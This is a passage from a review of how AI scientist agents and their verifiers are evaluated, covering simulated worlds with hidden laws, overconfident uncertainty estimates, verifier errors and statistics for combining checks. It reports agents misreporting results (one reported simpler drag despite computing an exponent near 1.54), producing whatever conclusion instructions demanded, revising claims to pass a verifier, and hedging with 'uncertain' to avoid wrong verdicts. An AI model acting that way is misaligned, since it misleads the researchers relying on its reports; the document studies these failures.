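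Chauhan reports four trials that passed both checks, but two of them were in familiar worlds. Accepting only the equations that predicted well would have meant accepting six false laws and two true ones, and rejecting three true ones.

Most of the false laws that predicted well came from the world with altered drag, the resistance that slows a moving object. The hidden drag grew with speed to the power 1.6. All five equations predicted well, but only one had the right form. In one trial, the agent calculated an exponent of about 1.54 but reported ordinary drag, proportional to speed, because that was simpler. The equation still passed, with errors of 2.3 and 8.4 per cent. Drag brings objects to rest under either law, so the predicted motions end up similar.

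In the gravity world, four of the five equations had an exponent near 2.3, but only one predicted well. Chauhan suggests that small errors built up over many orbits. For example, an equation that makes each orbit 1 per cent too short will put a planet a quarter of an orbit ahead after 25 orbits, even if its exponent is exactly right.

New data are therefore a good test only where the rival laws disagree. If the two drag laws give the same force at one speed, they differ by a factor of about 4 at ten times that speed. An experiment at the higher speed would easily distinguish them.

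Chauhan had attempted only 23 of the experiment's 60 planned runs, and one of those 23 failed for technical reasons. Only two of the graded runs were in familiar worlds, so the results can't show whether familiar laws misled the agent or the problems were simply hard. Chauhan had also not finished checking whether the data were good enough to tell the laws apart.

One pair of worlds had a design fault. Agents repeatedly found a quantity that stayed constant, as the task required, but it was not the one Chauhan had intended. Another pair had only one completed run. The main finding does not depend on these two pairs. Without them, 7 of 17 equations predicted well and 5 of the 17 had the right form.

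### Explanations that the agent's own data contradict

Eulig (2026), in *Position*, argues that AI scientists sometimes defend general claims that their own data contradict. The evidence comes from a simulated light detector buried in ice. Muons and electrons give off light as they pass, and the agent has to find out whether the light's arrival times can distinguish the two particles. In this simulation, a muon produces a sharp burst in the first few nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while an electron's light spreads over about 10 nanoseconds.

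Eulig ran 20 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. In four of the Claude trials and three of the Gemini trials, the agent got a result that its own data supported but explained it incorrectly.

Three of the five Claude agents that worked without hints made the same mistake. Each calculated the share of photons (particles of light) that arrived in roughly the first quarter of an event's total duration. At 10 metres from the detector, this share averaged 92 per cent for electrons and 69 per cent for muons, so the agents concluded that electron light arrives in a sharper early burst.

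The difference was real but came from the number of photons. A typical electron event had 114 photons and a typical muon event had 14. With more photons, one is more likely to arrive very late, which stretches the total duration and leaves most of the others in its first quarter. The share of photons arriving in the first nanosecond gives the opposite result, 37 per cent for muons and 17 per cent for electrons. At 25 metres, where both kinds of event had about four photons, the agents' measure was 51 per cent for both. Repeating the experiment at 10 metres would have confirmed the difference every time without exposing the mistake.

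In another set of trials, Eulig planted a false claim in the instructions. All five agents rejected it because their data contradicted it. One of them then missed an error of its own. It chose a poor measure, the spread of arrival times, and defended it by claiming that the geometry of a muon's path produces a spread of 10–15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.7 nanoseconds at 10 metres.

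Eulig proposes testing an agent's explanation by working out what it predicts under conditions the agent did not use to justify it, then comparing the prediction with data. This would have caught four of the seven wrong explanations. The numbers contradicting those four were already in the agents' tables, so a real laboratory could make this check without knowing the right answer. Catching the other three required someone who already knew a better measure. Eulig devised both checks after classifying the trials, so catching all seven does not show how well the checks would work on new trials. An explanation could also pass and still be wrong.

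The study shows that these errors happen, but not how common they are. It used one simulation and few trials, and Eulig alone classified them. When Eulig gave five agents a good measure and explained the physics behind it, all five used it correctly. Their difficulty was finding a sound measure, not doing the calculations.

### When the simulator leaves something out

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), a larger test with newer models, examines what happens when an agent has to use a faulty simulator. It gave nine models 93 tasks, three times each. The agent must measure how well an unknown material conducts heat, how much heat it stores and how fast it loses heat to the air. The agent receives data from one heating experiment, can design up to four more, and fits a simulator to the results. For each property, it reports a value and a range that it is 95 per cent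 sure contains the true value.

The "real" material is itself a more detailed simulation, so Weston and colleagues know the true values. In 38 of the tasks, the material has a feature that the agent's simulator lacks, such as a glued joint or a conductivity that changes with temperature. If the agent's ranges were honest, about 95 per cent of them would contain the truth. At the default settings, the results for these tasks were:

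| Model | Ranges that contained the truth |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% |
| Four older or open-weight models | 20–39% |

The agents also had to predict a measurement they could not make. The first five AI models in the table predicted it within their stated range every time, even when the properties they reported were wrong. As in Synthetic Universes, good predictions were poor evidence that the scientific model behind them was right.

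In one practice task, conductivity rose with temperature, and the true value at room temperature was 0.70. Opus heated the sample strongly in every experiment and reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Astra added experiments with gentle heating, in which the conductivity hardly changed, and reported 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72. Yet extending a straight line through two of Opus's results back to zero heating gives 0.71.

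Three of the models did no better when told to widen their ranges because the simulator might be wrong. Letting Opus reason for much longer, at its second-highest setting, raised its figure from 62 to 97 per cent. An error rate therefore applies only to the model and setting tested. Weston and colleagues tested only one kind of physical problem and did not compare the models with human scientists.

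### How a coarse time grid imitates missing physics

Hidden answers can also expose errors in a verifier. Oikonomou and Raonic (2026), in *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator*, tested a fixed program that checks equations against simulated data, for example on a substance that spreads while a current carries it. The program tries all 92 combinations of up to three terms from a list of eight possible terms. It accepts the best combination if the fit is good, reports that the list lacks a necessary term if the fit is bad, and gives no verdict if the fit is in between.

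The verifier works from a numerical summary of the data. It multiplies the data by several waves and adds up the results at a limited number of time points to estimate integrals (areas under curves). If an equation is true, both sides should give the same integral for every wave. But if the time points are too far apart to follow a wave, the estimates will be wrong.

A simpler equation shows how badly this can go. Suppose a quantity *u* starts at 1 and decays for one unit of time according to

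rate of change of *u* = *c* × *u*, with *c* = −1

The table uses a wave with five half-cycles and Simpson's rule, which the verifier also uses to compute integrals. To avoid estimating rates from noisy data, the method uses the slope of the wave instead of the rate of change of *u*, which gives the same integral in exact arithmetic.

| Time samples | Integral for the rate of change | Integral for *u* | Implied value of *c* |
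|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | +0.516 | 0.159 | +3.25 |
| 13 | −0.081 | 0.088 | −0.91 |
| Exact | −0.087 | 0.087 | −1.00 |

With seven samples, the quantity seems to grow. A smoother wave with one half-cycle still gives *c* ≈ −1, so no value of *c* fits both waves. A verifier that ignored the numerical error would conclude that the equation needs another term, although the equation is correct.

Oikonomou and Raonic found the same effect in their own tests. They measured the residual, the remaining mismatch as a fraction of the size of the data. The median residual for the best-fitting combination was 0.945 with seven samples and 0.0281 with 13. The verifier accepts an equation only if the residual is at most 0.05, and reports a missing term if it is 0.20 or more. With five waves and seven samples, it reported a missing term in all 600 cases where the list was complete. With 13 samples, it did so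 in 27.

With seven samples, the residual barely separated genuine missing terms from false alarms, with an AUC of 0.589, where guessing gives 0.5. With a fine grid, it separated them perfectly. More generally, Oikonomou and Raonic find that a verifier's conclusion becomes much less trustworthy when an agent selects the evidence based on the score it will earn.

### Why an error rate needs the share of cases answered

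As one safeguard, Oikonomou and Raonic accepted a verdict only if it was the same for summaries with two, three, four and five waves, all with the same number of time samples. Otherwise they left the case undecided. They compared this rule with always using one fine summary of 25 time samples and five waves, first on their own simulations and then on PDEBench, a public collection of simulated physics problems.

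| Test | Rule | Correct | Wrong | Undecided | Wrong, as a share of cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own simulations (1,800 cases) | Four summaries agree | 1,435 | 3 | 362 | 0.2% |
| Own simulations (1,800 cases) | One fine summary | 1,442 | 41 | 317 | 2.8% |
| PDEBench (900 cases) | Four summaries agree | 645 | 0 | 255 | 0% |
| PDEBench (900 cases) | One fine summary | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

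In the first test, the agreement rule left about 20 per cent of cases undecided and the fine summary almost 18 per cent. The agreement rule gave 38 fewer wrong verdicts than the fine summary but left 45 more cases undecided. It was therefore the better choice if a wrong verdict does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as an undecided case, which is likely in most laboratories.

On PDEBench, the two rules had the same error rate, but the fine summary was clearly better because it answered every case. The agreement rule also failed completely on one kind of problem, which its overall figure doesn't show. It left all 180 cases undecided when Oikonomou and Raonic removed a particular diffusion term from the list.

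Agreement also does not prove that a verdict is correct. In the three cases that the agreement rule got wrong, all four summaries gave the same false verdict, as did an even finer summary with 49 samples. The four summaries can share an error because they use the same data and overlapping sets of waves. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026) also withholds a verdict when checks disagree, but describes this as a convention rather than a calibrated guarantee.

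The problem of unanswered cases is worse when AI models do the checking. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a 2026 benchmark by Bansal and Gangwani, tests groups of AI agents that propose scientific claims, criticise them and try to refute them. The aim is to lower the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted claims that are false:

false discovery rate = false claims accepted / all claims accepted

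The models often answered "uncertain" to avoid a wrong verdict, and so failed to accept many true claims. In many conditions they accepted no claims at all, which rules out accepting a false claim but is no use for finding true ones. The false discovery rate was undefined in these conditions because its formula becomes 0/0.

GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake and accepted nearly every claim, with a false discovery rate of 0.75. If a system accepts every claim, its false discovery rate equals the share of false claims in the test. The same system would have a rate of 0.1 in a test where 10 per cent of the claims were false, without being any better at telling true claims from false ones.

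Suppose one checker judges all 100 claims in a test and gets 10 wrong, while another judges only the 20 easiest and gets none wrong. The second checker has an error rate of zero but leaves 80 claims for someone else to investigate. It is the better choice only if a wrong verdict does more than eight times as much harm as an unanswered claim. Readers can't make this comparison if a report gives only the error rate.

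"Uncertain" can also be the right answer. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) uses the label only for claims on which relevant evidence exists but is inconclusive. A good test should include some of these claims to distinguish a checker that recognises weak evidence from one that avoids hard questions.

### One dataset, two conclusions

When the data are real and nobody knows the answer, an agent can often find an analysis that supports the conclusion its user wants. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two AI agents the same US health survey from 2017–2018. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence of no relationship. Both agents had to use methods an epidemiologist could defend, but could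 choose which people to include, which other factors to adjust for and how to measure depression.

Each agent produced the result its instructions called for. The agents used different units for vitamin D, so the table gives agent B's figures in agent A's units. The outcome is a score from 0 to 27 on a depression questionnaire.

| Agent | Change in score for each extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D | 95% interval |
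|---|---|---|
| A | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| B | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because agent B's interval contains agent A's estimate. Agent B's analysis was less precise and did not rule out the effect that agent A reported. The written conclusions still point in opposite directions, and a reader who saw only one would not know how easily an agent could have reached the other.

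This is a single demonstration, and without the true answer it can't show which agent was closer. Researchers could turn it into a test with a hidden answer by shuffling the vitamin D measurements among the people in the survey. This would remove any real relationship but leave the rest of the data as messy as before. If agent A still found a significant benefit in many shuffled copies, its original finding would be weak evidence.

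If the agent ran 20 independent analyses of each copy, and each analysis had a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a significant benefit, it would find at least one such result in about 40 per cent of the copies. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure would be lower, and shuffling would measure it.

### How far the error rates carry over

The kinds of error in these tests almost certainly occur in real laboratories too, because their causes are not limited to invented worlds. Measurements can be too far apart in time, simulators leave things out, and different laws can make similar predictions. The error rates are much less likely to be the same.

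Noise alone can greatly change how often a check is wrong. Oikonomou and Raonic's agreement rule gave 3 wrong verdicts in 1,800 cases when noise was at most 0.5 per cent of the signal. In a further test, it was wrong in 7.5 per cent of cases with 1 per cent noise and in 65 per cent with 5 per cent noise. Many biological measurements are noisier than that. In the GPT-5 protein project, identical wells typically varied by 17 per cent. That percentage measures something different from the noise levels in the tests, but it would still be unwise to expect an error rate as low as 3 in 1,800 from a real assay.

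The rates also depend on whether the verifier suits the problem. Oikonomou and Raonic tried an early version on 15,000 cases with more complicated equations. Even with clean, detailed data, this verifier had been right only 57 per cent of the time. The agreement rule gave 6,761 wrong verdicts and was never correct in the 11,000 cases in which the right equation was on the list. The fixed fine summary gave only 1,322 wrong verdicts, mainly because it left more than half of the cases undecided.

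Invented worlds also tend to include the right answer among the choices. Weston and colleagues found that current models usually picked the right simulator from a list, but most did badly when every simulator on the list was wrong, although only three tasks tested this. A real discovery may require an idea that nobody has listed. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) argues that autonomous systems therefore need a way to stop and call for help when none of their hypotheses is adequate.

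*RSI for Science* points out that a physical test can be noisy, slow and costly, and sometimes destroys the sample. When Oikonomou and Raonic applied a related method to measurements of real water waves, it failed to recover the published four-term equation at any of four sampling rates. They don't conclude that the equation is wrong, and without a known answer to compare against, nobody can be sure whether the method or the equation was at fault.

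Real error rates may be lower than those measured in a test, because some invented worlds are unusually hard. Synthetic Universes deliberately makes familiar laws wrong, whereas in most real experiments an agent that relies on Newton's law of gravity will do well. Comparisons within a test are more likely than its error rates to hold for real experiments. For instance, going from seven to 13 time samples should reduce numerical error in real data too, though nobody can say by how much.

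A laboratory can get more relevant figures by hiding known answers among its own experiments, because the test then uses its own cells, robots and software. Weber's critics did something similar when they fed pulses of known energy into their detectors. To test the system that reported on compound X, staff could add unlabelled wells containing chemicals that inhibit luciferase but do not slow cell growth, then count how often the system wrongly reports slower growth.

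Even if the system avoided the mistake with all 20 hidden chemicals, its true error rate on similar chemicals could be as high as 14 per cent, using a 95 per cent upper limit. The result would also apply only to luciferase inhibitors. Staff would need different hidden samples to test for impurities, and they can't prepare samples for a fault that nobody has thought of.

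## How to weigh experiments, simulators and verifiers against one another

A laboratory can check a claim with an experiment, a simulator and a verifier. Each of these is sometimes wrong, and the laboratory has to combine the three results into one decision. If it knows the error rates and the errors are independent, it can multiply the likelihood ratios, as it would for repeated experiments. In practice, the errors are often not independent.

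### When one signal repeats another

Suppose an AI system proposes compounds that might slow the growth of leukaemia cells, and 5 per cent of its proposals are right. The laboratory puts each one through three checks:

| Check | Passes true claims | Passes false claims | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Likelihood ratio of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 0.125 |
| Verifier | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 0.125 |
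| Experiment | 85% | 5% | 17 | 0.16 |

A claim starts with odds of 1 to 19. If it passes all three checks and their errors are independent, the odds become 4.5 × 4.5 × 17/19, or about 18 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent.

Suppose the verifier is a language model that reads the simulator's output and always agrees with it. Its pass adds no evidence, so the odds are 4.5 × 17/19, or about 4, and the probability that the claim is true is about 80 per cent. About one in five such claims is false, not the one in twenty the laboratory would expect.

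The gap is wider before the experiment, when the laboratory is deciding which compounds to test. Passing both the simulator and the verifier raises the probability that a compound works from 5 to 52 per cent if the two checks are independent, but only to 19 per cent if the verifier just repeats the simulator. A laboratory that mistook the second case for the first would expect about half of its shortlist to work, when fewer than one in five compounds would.

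Partial copying also does a lot of damage. In this table the verifier copies the simulator on some claims and judges the rest independently:

| Claims on which the verifier copies | Combined likelihood ratio of both passes | Probability before the experiment | Probability after a positive experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.3 | 52% | 95% |
| 10% | 14.6 | 43% | 93% |
| 50% | 7.1 | 27% | 86% |
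| 100% | 4.5 | 19% | 80% |

If two independent checks each pass 20 per cent of false claims, both would pass a false claim only 4 per cent of the time. If one check copies the other's verdict on half of the claims, that rises to 12 per cent. A modest mistake about an error rate has little effect by comparison. If the verifier were independent but passed 25 per cent of false claims instead of 20, the final probability that the claim is true would still be about 94 per cent.

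Whether the combined evidence counts for or against a claim can depend on whether the methods' errors are related. Suppose a claim about a compound initially has a 5 per cent probability of being true. The experiment supports it, but the simulator and verifier both reject it. If the simulator and verifier err independently, the probability falls to about 1 per cent. If the verifier only repeats the simulator's result, the probability rises to 10 per cent, and the compound may be worth investigating further.

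For the same reason, no fixed ranking of experiments, simulators and verifiers can be right in every case. Passing both the simulator and the verifier multiplies a conclusion's odds of being correct by 20 if the two checks are independent, which is slightly more than a positive experiment does. If one check copies the other, passing both multiplies the odds by only 4.5.

An experiment can share errors with a simulator too. If developers trained the simulator on old luciferase assays, it may have learned to predict which chemicals dim the wells, including those that only inhibit luciferase. A new luciferase assay would confirm the simulator's mistakes. If one in ten false claims involves such a chemical, the 1/*s* ceiling applies to all the luciferase-based evidence together, and that evidence could not raise a claim's probability from 5 per cent to more than about 34 per cent.

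### Correcting a simulator with measurements

Simulators often have settings that nobody can measure directly, such as how strongly a drug acts inside a living cell. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, proposed a widely used way to estimate these settings, or parameters, from experiments. In words, their equation is:

observation = scale × simulator output + discrepancy + noise

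The simulator's output depends on the unknown parameters and on conditions the experimenter controls, such as the dose. The discrepancy is the systematic error that remains because the simulator leaves something out, and it can vary with the conditions. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method models the discrepancy as a smooth curve of unknown shape and estimates the curve and the parameters together. The corrected prediction is the simulator's scaled output plus the estimated discrepancy.

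*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) cites earlier work by Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showing that leaving out the discrepancy term can make both estimates and predictions biased and overconfident. But including it creates another problem, because changing the parameters can often have the same effect on the predictions as changing the discrepancy.

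Suppose a simulator predicts that a compound reduces cell growth by *k* percentage points for each micromolar of dose. Measurements at 1, 2 and 3 micromolar show reductions of 6, 12 and 18 points. To keep things simple, set the scale to 1 and ignore noise. At least two explanations fit the data perfectly:

| Explanation | *k* | Discrepancy | Prediction at 2.5 micromolar | Prediction at 10 micromolar |
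|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator is right | 6 | None | 15 points | 60 points |
| The simulator misses part of the effect | 4 | 2 × dose, within the measured range | 15 points | 40 points |

The last column assumes that the estimated discrepancy returns to zero far from the data, as in the usual version of the method. More measurements between 1 and 3 micromolar would not help choose between the explanations.

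Statisticians raised this problem in the discussion of Kennedy and O'Hagan's original paper, according to *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018). Tuo and Wu note in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) that the method can give unreasonable parameter values but is more robust when it predicts the physical response. In the example, both explanations give the same answer at 2.5 micromolar, so the laboratory can trust the prediction there without knowing *k*. But it can't trust a claim about *k* itself, which is a serious limitation if the AI system's claim is about a mechanism.

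*Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) gives the two cases in which a simulator's estimated parameters are sure to approach their true values as data accumulate. Either the simulator has no discrepancy from reality, or its discrepancy averages zero across the experimental conditions and is independent of the parameters. For a new phenomenon, the calibration data alone can't show whether either case holds.

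Li and Xiong deal with the ambiguity by adding assumptions. They separate the discrepancy that would remain with the correct parameters from the discrepancy that comes from using the wrong ones. They assume a value for the average of the first discrepancy over chosen ranges of conditions, using zero if nobody has better information. In the example, assuming a zero average between 1 and 3 micromolar gives *k* = 6. If *k* is really 4, this answer is wrong, but the fit will be just as good.

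Such assumptions can still be useful when engineers have good reasons for them. Li and Xiong applied their method to mirrors for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which manufacturers use to print computer chips. They report that it accurately predicted how the mirrors respond at temperatures far above those in the calibration data, and that it did much better than existing methods. This is a single application, reported by the method's developers, but it is a demanding test because the lower-temperature measurements alone could not determine how the mirrors respond at higher temperatures.

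Another remedy is to measure a second quantity. *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* describes research in which statisticians reduced the ambiguity by fitting several of a simulator's outputs together. For compound X, a chemist could measure how strongly it binds to the protein as well as how much it slows growth. If the simulator predicts both from the same parameter, fewer values of that parameter will fit both measurements.

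None of this corrects a faulty experiment. Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation allows for noise that averages out, but not for a systematic error in the measurements. If luciferase inhibition adds 20 points to every apparent reduction in growth, the method will attribute the 20-point gap to the simulator and adjust its predictions towards the wrong answer.

### Correcting many predictions with a few measurements

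A laboratory sometimes has thousands of predictions but can afford only a few measurements. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine them. For an average, the formula is:

estimate = average prediction + average of (measurement − prediction)

The average prediction covers all the cases, while the correction uses only those the laboratory measured. Suppose a model predicts the percentage of cells that survive treatment with each of 10,000 compounds, and its predictions average 62 per cent. Staff pick 100 of the compounds at random and measure them. Measured survival is on average 5 percentage points lower than predicted, and the differences have a standard deviation of 6 points.

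The corrected estimate is 62 − 5, or 57 per cent. Its standard error is about 6/√100, or 0.6 points, because the average of 10,000 predictions adds very little uncertainty. The 95 per cent interval is therefore 57 plus or minus about 1.2 points. If survival has a standard deviation of 15 points, the 100 measurements alone would give an interval of plus or minus 2.9 points. Without the predictions, the laboratory would need about 625 measurements to get the same precision.

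Prediction-powered inference doesn't require good predictions. Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumptions about the machine-learning system that supplies them, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that bad predictions merely fail to narrow the confidence interval. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, chosen automatically, that sets how much the estimate relies on the predictions, from not at all to fully.

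Skipping the correction is much riskier. The 10,000 uncorrected predictions would give an interval of well under one point on either side of 62, which is precise but 5 points away from the measurements. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns of a similar mistake in planning, where researchers who count predictions as measurements overestimate their statistical power and collect too little data.

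There are also limits on how a laboratory can use the corrected estimate:

- It describes the average, not any one compound. After a correction of 5 points, the prediction for compound X could easily still be wrong by 12 points.
- The measured compounds have to represent the rest. If staff measure only the most promising ones, the average error on those may not apply to the others.
- The model must not have learned from the same measurements. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* warns that its errors will then look too small, and the intervals will be too narrow.

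The correction's most important limit is that it treats every measurement as the truth. Suppose some of the 100 compounds inhibit luciferase, which makes average survival look 4 percentage points lower than it is. True average survival is then 61 per cent, which is outside the corrected interval of 55.8 to 58.2, and the original prediction of 62 was closer.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

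When there is no measurement that everyone accepts as the truth, a laboratory could estimate the accuracy of its checks from how often they agree. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that uses this idea to estimate how often different doctors make mistakes when they assess the same patients and nobody knows the right answers.

A simplified version has each check answer "true" or "false" and be equally accurate on true and false claims. If two checks have accuracies *a* and *b* and their errors are independent, then:

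agreement rate − disagreement rate = (2*a* − 1) × (2*b* − 1)

Suppose a laboratory runs a simulator, a verifier and an experiment on a large set of claims, with these results:

| Pair | Agree | Disagree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator and verifier | 74% | 26% | 0.48 |
| Simulator and experiment | 78% | 22% | 0.56 |
| Verifier and experiment | 71% | 29% | 0.42 |

There are three equations and three unknown accuracies. For the simulator, (2*a* − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.56/0.42 = 0.64, so 2*a* − 1 = 0.8 and its accuracy is 90 per cent. The same calculation gives 80 per cent for the verifier and 85 per cent for the experiment. (Accuracies of 10, 20 and 15 per cent would produce exactly the same agreement, so the laboratory also has to assume that the checks are better than guessing.)

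This method needs no known answers, but it works only if the errors are independent. Suppose the simulator and verifier tend to fail on the same claims, and are both wrong on 5 per cent of claims instead of 2. Their individual accuracies stay the same, but they now agree 80 per cent of the time, and the difference between their rates of agreement and disagreement rises from 0.48 to 0.60.

| Check | True accuracy | Estimate with the shared error |
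|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 90% | 95% |
| Verifier | 80% | 84% |
| Experiment | 85% | 81% |

The mistakes that the simulator and verifier share make both look more accurate. The experiment looks less accurate because it disagrees with them, and its estimated accuracy even falls below the verifier's. A laboratory that weighted the three by these estimates would rely too little on the experiment, the only check that could reveal the shared mistakes.

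The three agreement rates would not reveal the problem, because three accuracies can fit them exactly whether or not it exists. A fourth check would help by giving six agreement rates for four accuracies. If two of the four checks shared an error, probably no set of four accuracies would fit all six rates. But if all four checks relied on luciferase, the rates could fit perfectly, and the method would then be estimating how well each check predicts dim wells rather than fewer cells.

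### Calibrating checks on known cases

Trying a check on cases with known answers is a more direct way to find out how often it is wrong. Yao, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *VerifiedLab* for a system that turns research papers on perovskite solar cells into database records. (Perovskites are a family of crystals that absorb light well.) One language model fills in up to 97 fields about the best cell in each paper, such as its layers and efficiency, and another model, the verifier, judges the entries.

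Yao and colleagues compared verifiers' decisions with those of experts, who had prepared reference records for 150 papers, covering 13,350 field decisions. The experts worked independently and settled their disagreements before any verifier ran. Yao and colleagues also gave the verifiers written rules, for example that two names for the same chemical match but a reversed ratio does not. With these rules, the three commercial models they tested disagreed with the experts on a few decisions per thousand.

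Yao and colleagues also tested ten smaller models whose weights are public. The rules mostly helped verifiers that had been rejecting correct values because they were worded differently, but did not help two verifiers whose main fault was accepting wrong values. Overall accuracy can hide this fault. One comparison had 4,620 pairs of matching values and 548 pairs that did not match, so a verifier that accepted every pair would be right 89 per cent of the time without catching a single error. The laboratory therefore needs separate pass rates for true and false claims, which it also needs to calculate the likelihood ratio.

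The full database covers 10,258 papers, and two AI judges estimated the accuracy of each category of field. Their estimates differed by less than one percentage point in every category. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the judges could have reached the same average while marking different entries as wrong. One judge was also the model that had filled in the records, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this model may favour its own output.

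VerifiedLab sensibly restricts its AI agents to categories of data with high enough accuracy, so they leave out data on how long the solar cells last, which had the lowest accuracy. But each accuracy score covers a whole category, so individual values may still be wrong. The scores also measure only whether records match their papers, so a record can count as accurate even if it repeats an overstated efficiency from the paper.

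A good calibration set needs sound cases as well as faulty ones. In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) used the free version of ChatGPT to evaluate a student experiment that makes adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon. One version of the results was sound, and each of the other five contained a planted fault. Lavinda asked ChatGPT for an ordinary evaluation, then told it that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, and finally asked for a line-by-line check.

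ChatGPT caught three of the five faults at first and all five after the teaching assistant's supposed objection. But the objection also led it to raise speculative doubts about the sound version, although it kept the correct calculation. Without the sound version, Lavinda would have seen only the improvement. If a challenge made a verifier criticise every report, the criticism would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it would not help distinguish faulty reports from sound ones.

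One planted fault changed 2.75 millilitres of a starting material to 2.75 litres. ChatGPT accepted the larger volume, treated another ingredient as limiting the reaction, and calculated a yield of 51.2 per cent. When challenged, it identified the wrong unit but kept the same yield instead of correcting it to about 55.5 per cent. Finding a fault and correcting the results it affects are separate skills, so a laboratory should test both.

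Lavinda ran each version only once and coded the responses alone, so the study can't provide error rates. Three detections out of five are consistent with a true detection rate from about 15 to 95 per cent. The study is more useful as a design that a laboratory could repeat with many more cases.

### Why known accuracy may not carry over

Even precise error rates may not apply to new claims, partly because the share of true claims changes. Suppose half of the claims in a calibration set are true, and a verifier accepts 90 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. About 82 per cent of the claims it accepts will be true. If only 5 per cent of new claims are true, that share falls to about 19 per cent.

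The mix of cases can change quickly. In VerifiedLab's data, 43.5 per cent of the solar cells in papers published up to 2023 had an efficiency above 20 per cent, compared with 65.5 per cent in papers from 2025. A laboratory can allow for such a change by applying the likelihood ratio to the new starting odds, provided the pass rates have stayed the same.

Yao and colleagues studied only one kind of material and warn that their accuracy scores may not transfer to others. An AI system can also change the cases the verifier sees by revising a claim until the verifier accepts it. The accepted version is then more likely than a claim the laboratory picked at random to benefit from a weakness in the verifier. A calibration set should therefore include claims that the system has revised in this way.

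### When a system learns from its own accepted claims

Errors can build up if developers retrain an AI system on claims that a verifier has accepted. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) analyse this loop mathematically in *NOVA*. In each round, the system generates claims, the verifier accepts some, and the accepted claims influence what the system generates next.

As the system exhausts the easy discoveries, new true claims become rarer. If each particular discovery is unlikely to appear in any one round, then approximately:

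false acceptances / new true acceptances = (*d* × *U*) / (*r* × *M*)

Here *d* is the fraction of false claims that the verifier accepts, and *r* is the fraction of new true claims that it accepts. *U* is the fraction of generated claims that are false, and *M* is the fraction that are true and new. The rest are true claims the system already has.

Suppose the verifier accepts 90 per cent of new true claims and only 1 per cent of false ones, and half of all the generated claims are false. The last column gives the verifier's highest tolerable false-positive rate if the laboratory wants at most 10 per cent of these acceptances to be false:

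| Generated claims that are true and new | False share of acceptances | Highest tolerable false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 0.02% |

The verifier has the same error rates in every row, but its acceptances go from mostly true to mostly false. To keep the same share of acceptances true, the laboratory would have to make the false-positive rate a hundred times lower in the last row than in the first. If halving that rate doubles the work per claim, as in one case of a model that Avestimehr and colleagues consider, each claim would take a hundred times as much work.

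Retraining can amplify an early mistake. Suppose the system has accepted a false claim, and each round of retraining doubles how likely it is to generate that claim relative to a true one it has not yet found. After ten rounds, the ratio has grown about a thousandfold. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that if such an advantage persists, the system has some chance of never finding the true claim. They show that developers can limit this drift by repeatedly pulling the system back towards a fixed starting distribution. But this does not remove false claims that the verifier has already accepted.

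The result is purely theoretical, and it simplifies the loop. The formula counts a false claim each time the verifier accepts it but counts each true claim only once, so it may overstate how many different false claims accumulate. But Avestimehr and colleagues do not model correlated errors, which would probably lead the verifier to accept more false claims. If the verifier wrongly accepts a whole family of luciferase inhibitors, a system that learns from those acceptances will propose more of them, and the verifier's false-positive rate will rise.

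The basic conclusion follows from the falling share of true claims, so it doesn't depend on these details. Before each round of retraining, a laboratory should test a random sample of the accepted claims with an assay that the verifier does not depend on. The proportion that fail would show whether false claims are accumulating.

### When an experiment should not outrank a simulator

An experiment usually deserves more weight than a simulator for a new claim, but there are several exceptions.

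A negative result from a weak experiment is a poor reason to reject a claim that a reliable simulator supports. Suppose a simulator, tested on many closely similar cases, has passed 98 per cent of true claims and 2 per cent of false ones. A quick experiment has a power of only 30 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. If the simulator supports a claim and the experiment finds no effect, their likelihood ratios are 49 and 0.74, which multiply to about 36. A claim that started with a probability of 5 per cent now has a probability of about 66 per cent.

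An experiment may also measure the wrong thing. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Apodex Discovery*, a report from the AI company Apodex, that verifiers often have to use a measurable substitute when the definitive result is unavailable or would take too long. One of their examples is a laboratory measure of fitness used in place of a treatment's eventual benefit in a living body. An accurate assay of the substitute can still give the wrong answer about the treatment. A simulator with a good record of predicting the benefit itself may deserve more weight than the assay.

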